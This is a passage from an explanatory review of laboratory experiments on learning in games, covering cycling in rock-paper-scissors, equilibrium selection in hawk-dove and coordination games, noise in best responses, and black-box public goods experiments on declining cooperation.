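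The result is harder to reconcile with logit choice if precision is fixed. Wang and colleagues adjusted the exchange rate so that expected earnings were the same for every prize. The cash difference between a win and a loss was nearly twice as large with a prize of 100 as with a prize of 1.1. A population with the same precision at both prizes should have cycled nearly twice as fast with the larger one, but if anything the groups cycled more slowly.

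Wang and colleagues then sorted each player's next move by the result of the last round. After a win, players were much more likely to repeat their choice than to switch to either of the other two. After a loss, if the prize was 2 or more, they were most likely to switch to the choice that would have beaten their opponent's last move. For example, someone who lost with scissors against rock tended to choose paper next.

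Such responses can make a group cycle although nobody sees the group:

1. Suppose that slightly more people than usual choose rock.
2. Players with scissors then lose more often, and many of them switch to paper.
3. Players with paper win more often, and most of them stay.
4. The next round therefore has more paper, which helps scissors in the round after that.

To test whether this was enough, Wang and colleagues measured six response probabilities for each prize and calculated how fast groups with those probabilities would cycle. The calculated speeds were 0.035, 0.026, 0.030, 0.018 and 0.017 cycles per round, from the smallest prize to the largest. The observed speeds were 0.031, 0.027, 0.031, 0.022 and 0.018. A model in which each player's next choice depends only on their own last choice gave speeds close to zero.

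The agreement is impressive because Wang and colleagues did not tune any number to match the speeds. But the six probabilities come from the same rounds as the speeds, so the calculation shows that these responses are sufficient to produce the cycles, not that players followed a win-tie-loss rule. People who noisily chose the best reply to their last opponent's move would also stay after a win and switch to the winning reply after a loss. Pure reinforcement would explain why players stay or switch, but not which way losers move, since a player who learns only from their own payoff has no reason to prefer one alternative to the other. Cycling alone does not reveal which way losers move, because Wang and colleagues found that groups would cycle even if people who switched chose at random between the two alternatives, as long as winners and losers stayed at different rates.

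Players can also earn more than they would at equilibrium if they all use conditional responses. With a prize above 2, two players together earn more from a win and a loss than from a tie, so a group gains by having fewer ties. Wang and colleagues searched 2.4 billion sets of response probabilities and found some that would earn about 10% more than random choice if the prize was large. One of these is close to always choosing the best reply to the last opponent's choice, and would produce about one cycle every five rounds, far faster than any real group cycled. The students' actual responses earned only slightly more than random choice would.

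### Thinking ahead

Cycles can disappear when players anticipate them. Forecasts can stabilise the mixed equilibrium of Jordan's game, and in 1991 the economist Reinhard Selten proved a similar result for a large class of games in which players learn slowly. However, Frey and Goldstone (2013) argue in *Cyclic Game Dynamics Driven by Iterated Reasoning* that anticipation can also keep a cycle going.

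The "Mod Game" enlarges rock-paper-scissors to 24 numbered choices, arranged in a circle on the screen. Each player gets a point for every other player whose number is exactly one lower, and 1 counts as one above 24. With only three choices, someone who thinks three steps ahead makes the same choice as someone who doesn't think ahead at all, so an observer cannot tell them apart. With 24 choices, the distance people move around the circle is a better indication of how far ahead they think. In the only equilibrium, everyone chooses among all 24 numbers at random.

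Frey and Goldstone analysed 123 students in 22 groups of two to ten, who played 200 rounds with six seconds for each choice. Players saw everyone's choices after every round. In most groups, players clustered around a few numbers and moved around the circle together by an average of 4.7 numbers per round, completing a full circle in about five rounds. When Frey and Goldstone reversed the scoring so that players gained by being one lower, groups moved in the opposite direction. By the end, groups were moving 1.7 numbers per round faster than at the start.

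Thinking ahead did not stop the players because every number is beaten by the next one. If people expect the others to stay at 10, they choose 11. If they expect the others to reason this way, they choose 12. Each further step of reasoning moves the target again, so deeper reasoning makes the group move faster instead of settling. Clustering also raised everyone's earnings above what random play would give. In a group of eight, random choices produce 2.3 points per round in total, while four players on one number and four on the next would produce 16.

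It is less clear how far ahead people thought. Frey and Goldstone convert 4.7 numbers into about 2.4 steps of reasoning, which agrees with other experiments but depends on their assumption that each step equals two numbers. The scoring rule rewards moving ahead by one, and counting each number as a step would mean players thought almost five steps ahead. With six seconds to choose, many probably just continued the group's movement around the circle, as Frey and Goldstone acknowledge. Not every group cycled steadily. Two were hard to distinguish from random play, and two others moved much faster than the rest.

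The students earned an average of $1.33 on top of course credit, far less than usual in economic experiments. Frey and Goldstone excluded groups in which someone repeated the same number for 25 or more rounds, although including them did not change the main results. Low pay might explain careless or random play, but it does not explain why groups coordinated on a moving pattern that earned them more.

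### Many strategies or a continuous range

Some more recent experiments let people choose from a continuous range, such as a position along a line. Gary Charness and colleagues published an experiment in 2026 on location games in which many players could move at any time. *Eigenmanifold in Game* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed four versions of that experiment and two versions of an earlier one on prices.

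Wang, Yao and colleagues divided the continuous range of choices into intervals because a group choosing from such a range has no single centre to rotate around. They measured whether the shares of players in each pair of intervals tended to rise and fall in a fixed order, and compared the results with the patterns of rotation that the replicator dynamic predicts near the equilibrium. The main predicted pattern, a single wave that travels through the whole range, was statistically significant in all six data sets, whether the range had 10 intervals or 100.

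The direction of movement also changed with the payoffs. In one version of the location game, players moved down in small steps through the lower part of the range and then made large jumps up. In another, they moved up in small steps through the upper part and then dropped back to the middle. The main theoretical pattern predicted both the reversal and the part of the range where each cycle occurred.

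This is better evidence than the very small p-values in *Eigenmanifold in Game*, some of them below 10⁻⁸⁰. The paper's 60 tests come from only six data sets, each divided in ten ways. With 100 intervals, the regression treats 4,950 pairs as separate observations, although they all describe the same few groups. The patterns also do not identify how people learned, since other learning equations give similar ones. They do suggest that cycling is not limited to games with three labelled choices.

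### From the laboratory to larger populations

Population size matters most when applying these results elsewhere. If chance keeps a cycle going around a stable equilibrium, the cycle's size is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of people, so it would be about 30 times smaller among 6,000 people than among six. A limit cycle around an unstable equilibrium does not shrink this way as the population grows. The persistent cycles in stable games may therefore be a feature of small groups, while the larger cycles in unstable games are more likely to occur in large populations too. Experimenters could check this by varying group size while keeping payoffs fixed.

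The clearest cycles also depended on help from the software. In the slow condition, it showed players what every choice would earn and made them move gradually, much as a large population does when only a few people revise at a time. The experiment therefore fairly tests the theory under its own assumptions, but not whether people outside the laboratory meet them. The students at Zhejiang University had no such help, and their cycles were so weak that detecting them took thousands of choices.

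Players in all these experiments could also change strategy without penalty and learned the result within seconds. A shop that changes its prices or a commuter who tries a new route may wait days or weeks to learn whether the change helped, and outside conditions may change in the meantime. At one cycle every 35 decisions, someone who reconsiders once a week would take about eight months to complete a cycle and would probably mistake it for a seasonal effect.

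## Laboratory tests in games with several equilibria

Rock-paper-scissors has only one equilibrium, so the experiments in the last section could test only whether people settle there. Many games have several equilibria, and the payoffs alone do not determine which one people will reach. The learning equations predict which one, based on who meets whom and where play starts. Hawk-dove is a good test because changing only who meets whom should change the outcome.

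### Why the mix is stable in one population but not in two

Oprea and colleagues used the hawk-dove payoffs from earlier sections, multiplied by 6 and then increased by 3. A hawk gets 0 against a hawk and 15 against a dove, while a dove gets 3 against a hawk and 9 against a dove. If a share h of the opponents are hawks, a hawk earns on average 6 − 9h more than a dove.

When everyone meets everyone, h is the population's own share of hawks, which settles at two thirds, as before. This holds under any rule that makes the strategy with the higher payoff more common.

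The residents and newcomers of the earlier example, who meet only the other group, can have different hawk shares, x and y. Let p and q be the small amounts by which x and y exceed two thirds. Under the replicator dynamic:

1. Hawk's advantage in the first group is 6 − 9y, which equals −9q. Since x(1 − x) is about 2/9, p changes at the rate −2q. In the same way, q changes at the rate −2p.
2. Adding the two, p + q changes at the rate −2(p + q), so it shrinks.
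3. Subtracting them, p − q changes at the rate 2(p − q), so it grows.

The mix is now a saddle point, which attracts the population from some directions and repels it in others. If both groups had the same number of extra hawks, they would return to the mix. Any difference between the groups grows until one is all hawks and the other all doves.

The replicator dynamic also predicts that the group that starts with more hawks will become the hawks. Other rules guarantee this only if one group starts above two thirds hawks and the other below. In that case the first group keeps gaining hawks and the second keeps losing them, as long as people move towards the strategy with the higher payoff.

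### The same people in one population and in two

Oprea and colleagues ran eight sessions, seven with 12 students and one with 10. Each session had ten two-minute periods with a single population and ten with two groups. Half the sessions started with the single population and half with the two groups. The instructions mentioned both kinds of matching, but players did not know which one was being used, and the screen looked the same for both. Players could switch at any time and saw their opponents' average choice and payoff.

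The payoffs gave half the players a strong reason to resist a pure equilibrium. There, the hawks earn 15 and the doves only 3, whereas everyone earns 5 at the mix. The results at the end of a period were:

| measure | one population, predicted | observed | two groups, predicted | observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **gap between the groups' hawk shares** | 0.21 | 0.23 | 1 | 0.60 |
| **earnings as a share of the maximum** | 56% | 55% | 100% | 77% |

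In the one-population periods the groups were only labels, but one would usually have more hawks than the other by chance. With about six people in each group, the average gap between their shares of hawks should be 0.21. The overall share of hawks reached two thirds within seconds and stayed close to it.

With two groups, the same people separated, one group mostly playing hawk and the other mostly dove. The separation was incomplete after two minutes, but earnings were still rising. On average, one player in the hawkish group still played dove, and one or two in the dovish group played hawk. A player who departs from the equilibrium loses 3 points in the dovish group and 6 in the hawkish group, which may be why the dovish group conformed less.

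Earlier experiments with fewer, simultaneous choices had given much weaker results. Oprea and colleagues report that when Friedman had two groups play hawk-dove for 10 to 16 rounds, the groups came within one player of the predicted pure equilibrium in only 14% of cases. In 81%, they stayed within two players of the mixed equilibrium. Groups near a saddle point should separate slowly, because a small gap between them grows slowly at first.

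### Which group becomes the hawks

The computer gave everyone a random action at the start of each period, which let Oprea and colleagues test whether the starting point determined the outcome. Sometimes the random start put one group above two thirds hawks and the other below. If the group above two thirds had also been the hawkish one in the previous period, the groups returned to their previous roles about 90% of the time. If the start reversed the groups, they were about equally likely to return to their previous roles or to swap them. When both groups started on the same side of two thirds, the starting shares made no detectable difference, and the groups usually returned to their previous roles.

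The equations therefore predicted the type of equilibrium better than they predicted which group would be the hawks. The equations use only the current population state, but people remembered the previous period. A reversed start cancelled the effect of that memory but did not outweigh it.

Individual behaviour was much less orderly than the averages. In a single population, only about 60% of players were using the strategy with the higher payoff at any moment, and this share did not rise with practice. Players had little incentive to choose better, because hawk and dove had almost the same payoff near the mixed equilibrium. With two groups, the payoff gap widened as one group moved toward hawk and the other toward dove, and the share using the better strategy rose to about 80%.

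The typical person also did not randomise two to one, although the population as a whole showed the two-thirds mix. About half of the people spent at least 80% of a period on one strategy, more often hawk, while some of the others switched frequently.

### Meeting both groups

People often deal with both their own group and another, as a village trader may when bargaining with neighbours and visitors without knowing who is who. In *Equilibrium Selection with Coupled Populations in Hawk-Dove Games*, Benndorf, Martinez-Martinez and Normann (2016) weighted payoffs from the other group by κ and payoffs from one's own group by 1 − κ. With κ = 0, the groups are separate single populations, and with κ = 1, they play the two-group game.

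By the earlier calculation, behaviour should change when κ passes one half. Each group now responds to a weighted average of the two hawk shares, so p changes at the rate −2[(1 − κ)p + κq] and q at the rate −2[(1 − κ)q + κp]. The gap p − q then changes at the rate 2(2κ − 1)(p − q), so it shrinks when κ is below one half and grows when κ is above.

When κ is just above one half, the theory predicts a new outcome in which one group plays only hawk and the other plays a mix of hawk and dove. The second group mixes because its members still meet one another and cannot all gain by playing dove. At κ = 0.6, one sixth of this group should be hawks, and from κ = 2/3 upwards, none should be.

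Benndorf and colleagues tested six values of κ in six sessions with 24 players each. Two groups of 12 played for 210 seconds at each value, in varying order, and players changed groups between periods. The gap in hawk shares over the last 60 seconds was:

| κ | predicted gap | observed gap |
|---|---|---|
| **0, 0.2 and 0.4** | 0 | 0 to 0.13 |
| **0.6** | 0.83 | about 0.15 in three sessions; 0.31, 0.37 and 0.65 in the others |
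| **0.8** | 1 | 0.70 to 0.95 in five sessions, 0.45 in one |
| **1** | 1 | 0.93 on average |

As predicted, groups separated at high but not low values of κ, though the change was less abrupt and came at different values of κ in different sessions. One likely reason is that the replicator dynamic widens a small gap between groups only a fifth as fast at κ = 0.6 as at κ = 1.

Noise could also raise the switch point. Under the logit dynamic, noise makes people choose more evenly, which works against separation, so the gap starts to grow only at a higher κ. With these payoffs, the switch point is about 0.55 if precision is 5 per point and about 0.74 if precision is 1. Groups that differ in precision would therefore separate at different values of κ.

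Other results also favour logit choice over the replicator dynamic. When κ was 0.4 or less, the share of hawks was usually below two thirds, and logit choice would push it downward. Benndorf and Martínez-Martínez later found the same bias, along with weaker separation than the replicator dynamic predicts. But some doves may have resisted by deliberately trying to take over the better role. This might explain why the hawkish group changed several times in some sessions at κ = 0.8. In another experiment, Benndorf, Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2021) tested 48 variants of such games and again largely confirmed the theory, with some systematic deviations.

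### Basins of attraction in coordination games

In hawk-dove, the two pure equilibria differ only in who gets the better role. In many coordination games, one equilibrium is better for everyone, yet learning may still lead to the worse one. The outcome depends on each equilibrium's basin of attraction, the set of starting points from which play reaches it.

Suppose that n people each choose high or low effort. Low effort always pays 3. High effort pays 4 if everyone else also chooses it, and otherwise 0. If each of the others chooses high effort with probability z, high effort is the better choice only when 4zⁿ⁻¹ is above 3. With two people, z must exceed 75%, as in the stag hunt. With ten people, it must exceed about 97%, so even a group that starts with 90% choosing high effort should end up all choosing low effort.

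In 1990, John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil published experiments on a related game with more effort levels, in which the lowest effort in the group affects everyone's payoff. Large groups consistently ended up at the inferior equilibrium. In 1991, Vincent Crawford pointed out that the equilibria people abandoned in these experiments were largely ones that are not evolutionarily stable. High effort can be unstable in this sense because, as in the example above, one person who switches to low effort gets 3, while everyone who continues with high effort gets 0.

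These results support learning in general more than any particular learning rule. Lim and Neary (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation of Stochastic Adjustment Dynamics*, note that all the standard models of learning with mistakes lead to the inferior equilibrium in this game, so the experiments cannot distinguish between them.

Experience can also change the outcome. *Equilibrium Selection in Network Coordination Games* reports an experiment in which experienced players reached the equilibrium that was riskier but better for everyone. Inexperienced groups reached an equilibrium by adjusting their choices, and the structure of their network did not affect how likely they were to reach the better one. Predicting the outcome therefore requires knowing what people expect at the start as well as the basins of attraction.

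### When a stability test is too crude

Evolutionary stability classifies an equilibrium but does not describe how people's choices change over time. Stephenson (2018), in *Coordination and Evolutionary Dynamics*, compared tests of evolutionary stability with the full learning equations. In the experiment, ten attackers each chose one of two targets to attack, and ten defenders each chose one to defend. Attackers wanted to avoid defenders, and defenders wanted to match attackers. Players also earned more if others in their own group chose the same target.

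Let M be the weight on the conflict between the groups and C the weight on coordination within them. Because M was always larger than C, the only equilibrium was an even split in both groups. It is neutrally stable if C is zero, but any positive C makes it evolutionarily unstable.

The logit dynamic gives a more gradual prediction. As in rock-paper-scissors, small deviations rotate around the equilibrium and die out if the precision λ is low enough. Here they grow at the rate λC/2 − 1, so the equilibrium is stable when λ is below 2/C.

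Stephenson ran two sessions for each of three sets of payoffs, in dollars per minute. Players could adjust continuously during eight periods of 40 seconds, and the screen showed what each target was currently paying. Distance here is from the even split, with each group's share of one target as a coordinate:

| M | C | logit equilibrium stable if λ is below | average distance from equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
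| **5.00** | 0 | any value | 0.067 |
| **4.80** | 0.20 | 10 | 0.071 |
| **2.60** | 2.40 | 0.83 | 0.226 |

Weak coordination barely changed the distance, although it changes the result of the evolutionary stability test. Strong coordination tripled the distance. Logit predictions with an intermediate precision, such as the 1.7 Stephenson used to illustrate them, account for both results. The statistical tests overstate the certainty because they treat periods as separate observations when each condition had only two sessions, but the difference in distance is large.

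Players often switched to the worse-paying target, although they switched to the better one more often. Under the best-response and Smith dynamics, nobody would switch to a worse strategy. The noise in logit choice therefore describes something people do, as well as conveniently smoothing an equation, and it can determine whether play settles.

### Departures from the best response

In the theory of rare mistakes, the pattern of mistakes determines which equilibrium lasts longest. To measure this pattern, Lim and Neary had 12 groups of 20 students play a coordination game for 200 rounds. In each group, some players preferred action a (type A) and others preferred b (type B), but everyone gained from choosing the same action as others. In one version, a type A player averaged 57 points if everyone chose a and 43 if everyone chose b, while a type B player averaged 33 and 67, respectively. Each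 type choosing its own preferred action was also an equilibrium.

After each round, players learned how many people had chosen each action. They then chose the best response to those counts 92.4% of the time. The other 7.6% of choices were enough to move the population from one basin of attraction to another between 5 and 27 times per session.

A player who departed from the best response in one round departed again in the next about half the time, compared with 3% to 4% after a best response. Repeated departures were five to nine times as common as they would have been if departures had been independent. In a survey afterwards, some players said they had departed to show others that they were unhappy with the current outcome. When a was the best response, type B players departed 18% to 35% of the time, and type A players 1% to 7%.

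Lim and Neary conclude that departures from the best response depended on its payoff but not on the payoff of the alternative, which contradicts logit choice. Their data support this less strongly than it appears, because the two payoffs are linked. When more people choose a, the payoff of a always rises and that of b falls. For a given type of player and best response, one payoff can be calculated from the other, so a regression can hardly separate their effects. The differences between the types are also consistent with players departing less often when they lose more by it. When everyone chooses a in the version above, a type B player who departs loses 33 points and a type A player loses 57, and type B players depart more often.

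Mäs and Nax (2016), in *A behavioral study of “noise” in coordination games*, found clearer evidence that people depart from their best response less often when doing so would lower their payoff more. In their data, 96% of decisions were best responses. They found little sign that departures clustered in time, but some people departed more often than others. These differences could explain part of the repetition that Lim and Neary observed.

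Mäs and Helbing (2020), in *Random Deviations Improve Micro–Macro Predictions*, describe the same experiments in more detail. Groups of 20 sat in a virtual circle, and each player saw the choices of four neighbours. In each of 150 rounds, players chose red or blue. They earned 1 for each neighbour who chose the same colour, plus a bonus for choosing their own preferred colour, which was red for half the players and blue for the other half. The logit rule fitted their choices with a precision of 1.5, which implies that players departed from the best reply about 18% of the time when this reduced their earnings by 1, 1% when it reduced them by 3 and less than 0.1% when it reduced them by 5.

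### How a few departures change the outcome

Suppose that preferences alternate around the circle, each player is linked to the two nearest people on each side, and everyone starts with their preferred colour. Each player then matches two of their four neighbours. If the bonus is 1, staying pays 3 and switching pays 2, so no player who chooses the best response will switch.

But suppose that two players who prefer blue, on either side of someone who prefers red, both switch to red. The next blue player now has three red neighbours and would earn 3 from red but only 2 from blue, so that player switches too, and the change spreads around the circle. With a bonus of 3, the same player would earn 4 from blue and would not switch.

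The results matched the prediction from this argument. All three groups with the smaller bonus soon agreed on one colour, while all three with the larger bonus kept both colours. A model without departures would have predicted almost every individual choice correctly but missed the outcome in the groups with the smaller bonus.

Random departures from the best response were not always enough to predict the outcome. When Mäs and Helbing rearranged the links so that everyone's neighbours preferred the other colour, all three groups quickly agreed on one colour. With the smaller bonus, even the logit model predicts that players keep switching colours together for the whole experiment. If everyone starts with their own favourite, nobody matches their neighbours, and the best response to the last round is to switch. Because everyone switches at once, they still fail to match and should switch again.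 Players presumably noticed this alternation and stopped assuming that their neighbours would repeat their last choices.

### What this means for counting mistakes

Lim and Neary's three versions show how much the theory of rare mistakes depends on the type of mistake. "Directed" mistakes are those that only players who dislike the current outcome make, in favour of their own preferred action:

| version | equally likely mistakes | logit mistakes | directed mistakes | where groups ended |
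|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | all b | all b | all b | all b |
| **2** | all a | all a | all b | all a |
| **3** | all a | all b | all b | all a |

The model with equally likely mistakes predicts all three outcomes, although it describes individual behaviour worst. Its success may have little to do with long-run behaviour. In version 1, groups started close to the outcome in which each type chooses its preferred action. If groups also started close to it in versions 2 and 3, the payoffs imply that all-a was easier to reach than all-b. In version 2, two departures from that outcome would set off a move to all-a, while a move to all-b would take four. In version 3, the numbers are one and seven.

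Counting departures is useful for judging how easily a group can leave its current outcome, as it was in the circle. It is much less reliable for predicting where a group will spend most of its time in the very long run, because small differences in probability multiply over that time. The count also assumes that people respond to a departure in the usual way. Reactions to departures in the network experiment with experienced players cast doubt on the claim that noise favours the safer equilibrium.

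The amount of noise in a person's choices can vary with the situation. *Coordination with Cognitive Noise* (Frydman and Nunnari, 2025) attributes nearly half the variability in its players' choices to imprecise mental processing of the game. Players coordinated more often when the experimenters drew payoffs from a narrower range, so people can make mistakes at different rates in the same game depending on which other games they have been playing.

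## Laboratory tests with players who see only their own payoffs

Young's trial-and-error rule uses only a player's own choices and payoffs. Most of the experiments described so far gave people more information, such as what others had chosen or what each option would have paid. To test whether people can learn from payoffs alone, experimenters have to hide the game as well as the other players.

### A game inside a box

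These tests usually use a public goods game. Each member of a group gets some coins and decides how many to put into a common fund. The experimenter multiplies the fund and divides it equally among all members, whatever they contributed. Suppose four people get 40 coins each and the multiplier is 1.6. Each coin in the fund then pays every member 0.4, so the contributor loses 0.6 while the other three gain 1.2 between them. If everyone contributes everything, they end up with 64 coins each, compared with 40 if nobody contributes. Yet each member earns most by contributing nothing, whatever the others do. With a multiplier of 6.4, a coin pays its contributor 1.6, so each member earns most by contributing everything.

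In *Learning in a black box* (2016), Nax, Burton-Chellew and colleagues had people play both versions without telling them it was a game. The instructions described a "black box" that converted coins into a different number of coins, using a fixed mathematical function with a random component. In reality, the varying part came from the contributions of three other people in the room. After each round, players learned only how many coins they had received.

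The 236 participants each played four games of 20 rounds, making 18,880 decisions in all. The computer put them into new groups of four every round. Everyone played two black-box games, one with each multiplier, and two games with more information. In the standard condition, players knew the rules and saw what their group had contributed. In the enhanced condition, they also saw what the other members had earned. The main results come from the 124 people who started with the black box and so had no earlier game to learn from.

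### Five search patterns

Nax and colleagues tested five predictions drawn from several trial-and-error rules, including Young's and one that biologists use to describe bees. Bees search nearby while a patch of flowers keeps yielding nectar, and fly far away when the yield drops. Each prediction compares what people do after their payoff falls with what they do after it rises or stays the same. The black-box results were:

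| pattern | measure | payoff steady or higher | payoff lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| **asymmetric inertia** | how often people repeat their contribution | 33% | 23% |
| **asymmetric breadth** | average size of a change, in coins | 9.2 | 11.4 |
| **asymmetric volatility** | standard deviation of changes, in coins | 13.6 | 15.6 |
| **reversion** | how often people return to their previous contribution after a change | 8% | 21% |
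| **directional bias** | next change after an increase, in coins | −1.6 | −6.5 |
| **directional bias** | next change after a decrease, in coins | +2.5 | +5.5 |

All the differences are statistically significant. After allowing for differences between people, sessions and rounds, Nax and colleagues estimate that a fall in payoff reduces inertia by 12 percentage points. The directional bias is relative, since people who had just raised their contribution tended to lower it next even if their payoff had risen, though by much less than after a failure. They may have lowered it because they had less room to go higher.

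Cross's reinforcement rule would also produce some inertia and reversion, because choices with higher payoffs become more likely. But it treats 10 coins and 11 coins as unrelated choices, so it cannot explain why people search more widely or keep moving in a direction that worked.

When someone contributes the same amount twice in a row, any change in their payoff must come from the other players. People in this position were 13 percentage points more likely to change their contribution after their payoff fell than after it rose. This roughly matches Young's rule, and in Young's proof the same reaction spreads disturbances until everyone is searching. However, the proof also requires players to experiment rarely when they are content, and these players changed their contributions two thirds of the time even when their payoffs had not fallen, which is far too often to stay at an equilibrium.

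The patterns mostly persisted when players knew the rules. A fall in payoff still reduced inertia, and it increased the average size of changes by 1.4 coins, compared with 2.3 in the black box. But reversion did not appear in the standard condition with the high multiplier, and the directional bias after a decrease was too small to distinguish from zero.

Players who understand the rules don't need to learn from last round's payoff, so the patterns suggest that many had not worked out which contribution was best. But a player's payoff also falls when the rest of the group contributes less, and someone who understood the game perfectly might change their contribution because they resented that.

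### How much of a payoff is one's own doing

In the black box, players came closer to their most profitable choice with the low multiplier. Their contributions moved from nearly random towards zero, while with the high multiplier only some players discovered that they should contribute everything. A mistake costs 0.6 per coin in both games, so its cost does not explain the difference.

Burton-Chellew and West (2021), in *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*, argue that other people's contributions can hide the effect of one's own. They measure this with an index called influence. Let N be the number of players and r the amount that each coin in the fund pays every member, and count each player's coins as 1:

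1. By contributing everything instead of nothing, a player changes their own payoff by |1 − r|.
2. Each of the others can add at most r to it, so together they can change it by r(N − 1).
3. Influence is the player's own part of this range, |1 − r| / (|1 − r| + r(N − 1)).

With three players and r = 0.4, influence is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.8), or 43%. With 12 players and the same r, it falls to 0.6/(0.6 + 4.4), or 12%. With three players and r = 0.8, it is 0.2/(0.2 + 1.6), or 11%. In the experiment by Nax and colleagues, influence was 33% with the low multiplier and 11% with the high one, which fits the difference in how well people learned.

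Burton-Chellew and West tested the first three cases as black boxes, with 216 people who each had 20 coins per round for 16 rounds. Where influence was 43%, contributions fell from 46% of the coins to 15%. In the other two boxes, contributions finished at just over 50%, so on average people had learned nothing. The black boxes hid the social nature of the game. When asked what the experiment was about, at most five people mentioned anything social, and more than half wrote that it was about risk, gambling or investing.

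If everyone chose at random, the correlation between a player's contributions and payoffs would be about −0.73 in the easy box. In the difficult boxes it would be weaker, about −0.41 with 12 players and −0.17 with r = 0.8. After 16 rounds, about a quarter of the players with r = 0.8 would find that higher contributions had gone with higher payoffs by chance. With 12 players, only about one in 17 would. People failed to learn there too, so they apparently learn less from their payoffs than a statistician could.

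In a later experiment, reported in *The Black Box as a Control for Payoff-Based Learning in Economic Games*, Burton-Chellew and West (2022) replaced the other players with computers that contributed at random. People learned about as fast as they had with human partners, so the learning did not depend on others learning at the same time. They learned more when the two difficult boxes lasted 40 rounds instead of 16. Final contributions averaged 5.4 coins rather than 9.7 with 12 players, and 6.2 rather than 9.4 with r = 0.8.

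### Two explanations for falling contributions

Contributions also decline in ordinary public goods games, where people know they are in a group and have read the rules. Economists have argued for decades about why. According to the learning account, many people start unsure or mistaken about what pays best, and gradually discover that contributing costs them money.

In the rival account, conditional cooperation, most people understand the game and will contribute if others do, but they dislike unfairness and do not want to give more than others. They start too optimistic, discover that some members give nothing, and cut back. For example, if one person in four always gives nothing and the rest match the previous round's average, contributions fall by a quarter every round, even though nobody has learned anything about payoffs.

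The main evidence for conditional cooperation comes from experiments in which people state in advance how much they would contribute for each possible average contribution by the others. *Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hausladen, Engel and Schubert, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of such experiments in which 61% of people made their contributions depend on what others gave, while 19% gave nothing regardless.

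Average contributions over time do not settle the matter. Burton-Chellew and West found that they were largely the same in the black box as in standard games. Bayer, Renner and Sausgruber (2012), in *Confusion and Learning in the Voluntary Contributions Game*, also gave players limited information but concluded that simple learning cannot produce the pattern of contributions usually attributed to conditional cooperators. Even if the averages matched exactly, two different processes could have produced them. The accounts do differ in other predictions:

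| situation | learning from payoffs | conditional cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| **smaller group or lower return per coin** | faster decline | same decline, in the simplest version |
| **players see their payoffs as well as others' contributions** | faster decline than with contributions alone | no difference, because players can work out their payoffs |
| **contributing everything is best for everyone** | contributions start lower and rise slowly | full contributions from the start |
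| **partners are computers** | contributions that fall with experience | no contributions |
| **well-trained players** | equally low contributions with people and computers | higher contributions with people |
| **surprise restart** | contributions stay low | contributions may recover |

### The rate of decline in 237 games

Burton-Chellew and West tested the prediction about group size and returns using data from 237 published games with 17,940 participants. Groups had between 2 and 100 members, and each coin contributed returned between 0.02 and 0.8 coins to every member. Contributions started at 49% on average and fell by 2.4 percentage points per round.

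Contributions fell faster in smaller groups and in games with lower returns, as the learning account predicts. Influence predicted the speed of the decline better than group size and return did as separate variables, and the correlation between contributions and payoffs in simulated random play predicted it better still. This makes sense because influence is almost the same in the two difficult black boxes, even though the correlation is much weaker in one of them.

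Influence had no detectable effect on the speed of decline in the 27 games where players could see what each member of their group had contributed and earned. Within a group, those who contribute less always earn more, so players could learn this by comparing themselves with others, even when they could learn little from their own payoffs.

Burton-Chellew and West also analysed ten games, with 255 participants, in which contributing everything was best for both the individual and the group. Participants began by contributing only 66% of what they could, and their contributions rose faster where they had more influence. A selfish or generous person who understood these games would have contributed everything. Some participants may have held back out of spite, to keep others from earning more, but spite does not explain why influence affected how fast contributions rose.

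Burton-Chellew and West found that influence fitted the data better than several definitions of fairness and several versions of the idea that conditional cooperators are more patient with free riders when contributions do more good. Such patience would also slow the decline at high returns. *Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation* provides further evidence against this idea, reporting that higher returns did not lead people to give more in games played only once.

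Burton-Chellew and West assume that the proportion of conditional cooperators is the same at every group size and return. They also compare averages from different studies, and those studies may differ in ways their statistical controls did not capture. An experiment that varies only what people see is a more direct test.

### Separating the two kinds of feedback

Players in most public goods experiments see both their own payoffs and what others contributed. The two are closely related, because a group that contributes more also pays its members more. Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022), in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation*, therefore showed them separately. They explained the rules in full to 616 people in Lausanne, who then played nine rounds in fixed groups of four with r = 0.4. The groups differed only in their feedback after each round:

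| feedback | groups | decline per round, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| **none** | 21 | 1.0 |
| **others' contributions** | 53 | 1.9 |
| **own payoff** | 40 | 3.6 |
| **both** | 40 | 3.4 |

Players who saw only their own payoffs could have used them to calculate what the others had given, and then responded to that. The comparison between groups that saw others' contributions and groups that saw both avoids this problem. Adding payoffs told players nothing that they could not already work out, yet contributions fell 1.5 percentage points per round faster. People who fully understood the game and cared only about others' contributions would not have reacted this way. (Seeing a low payoff might make unfairness feel worse, but that would be a different theory from responding to contributions alone.)

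Burton-Chellew and Guérin call the effect of seeing others' contributions negligible, which is too strong. Contributions fell 0.9 points per round faster in groups that saw them than in groups without feedback, and the true difference could be anything from about half a point slower to two points faster. Conditional cooperation may therefore explain part of the decline. Contributions also fell slightly without any feedback, which neither conditional cooperation nor trial-and-error learning directly predicts, though players had time to think and could reread the instructions.

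### Playing with computers

Someone who contributes to a group of computers gives up money without helping another player. In *Revisiting kindness and confusion in public goods experiments*, Houser and Kurzban (2002) used this to estimate that about half of all contributions in an ordinary game are due to confusion. They also found that reduced confusion could account for the whole decline in contributions. The method is imperfect because people might contribute to save the experimenter money.

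Burton-Chellew and Guérin had everyone play one round with computers before the main game and another after it. They told players that the computers would choose at random and that nobody else's earnings were at stake. Before the main game, 82% of people contributed, and the average contribution was 41% of a player's coins. Afterward, the average was between 27% and 35%, depending on the feedback, and giving fell most among people who had seen their payoffs. Disappointment with other people does not explain this drop, since the players knew they were playing with computers.

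Experiments in which people play with computers also raise doubts about the evidence from contributions that people state in advance. *What Drives Conditional Cooperation in Public Good Games* describes two studies in which about half of the participants still appeared to be conditional cooperators when they played with computers. They may have thought that matching the others' contributions would earn them the most.

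### Does better training remove the confusion?

The strongest recent evidence for social motives comes from two experiments by Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*. They gave players extra training and found that people contributed more with human partners than with computers. They concluded that concern for others, not confusion, is the crucial factor when people play with each other.

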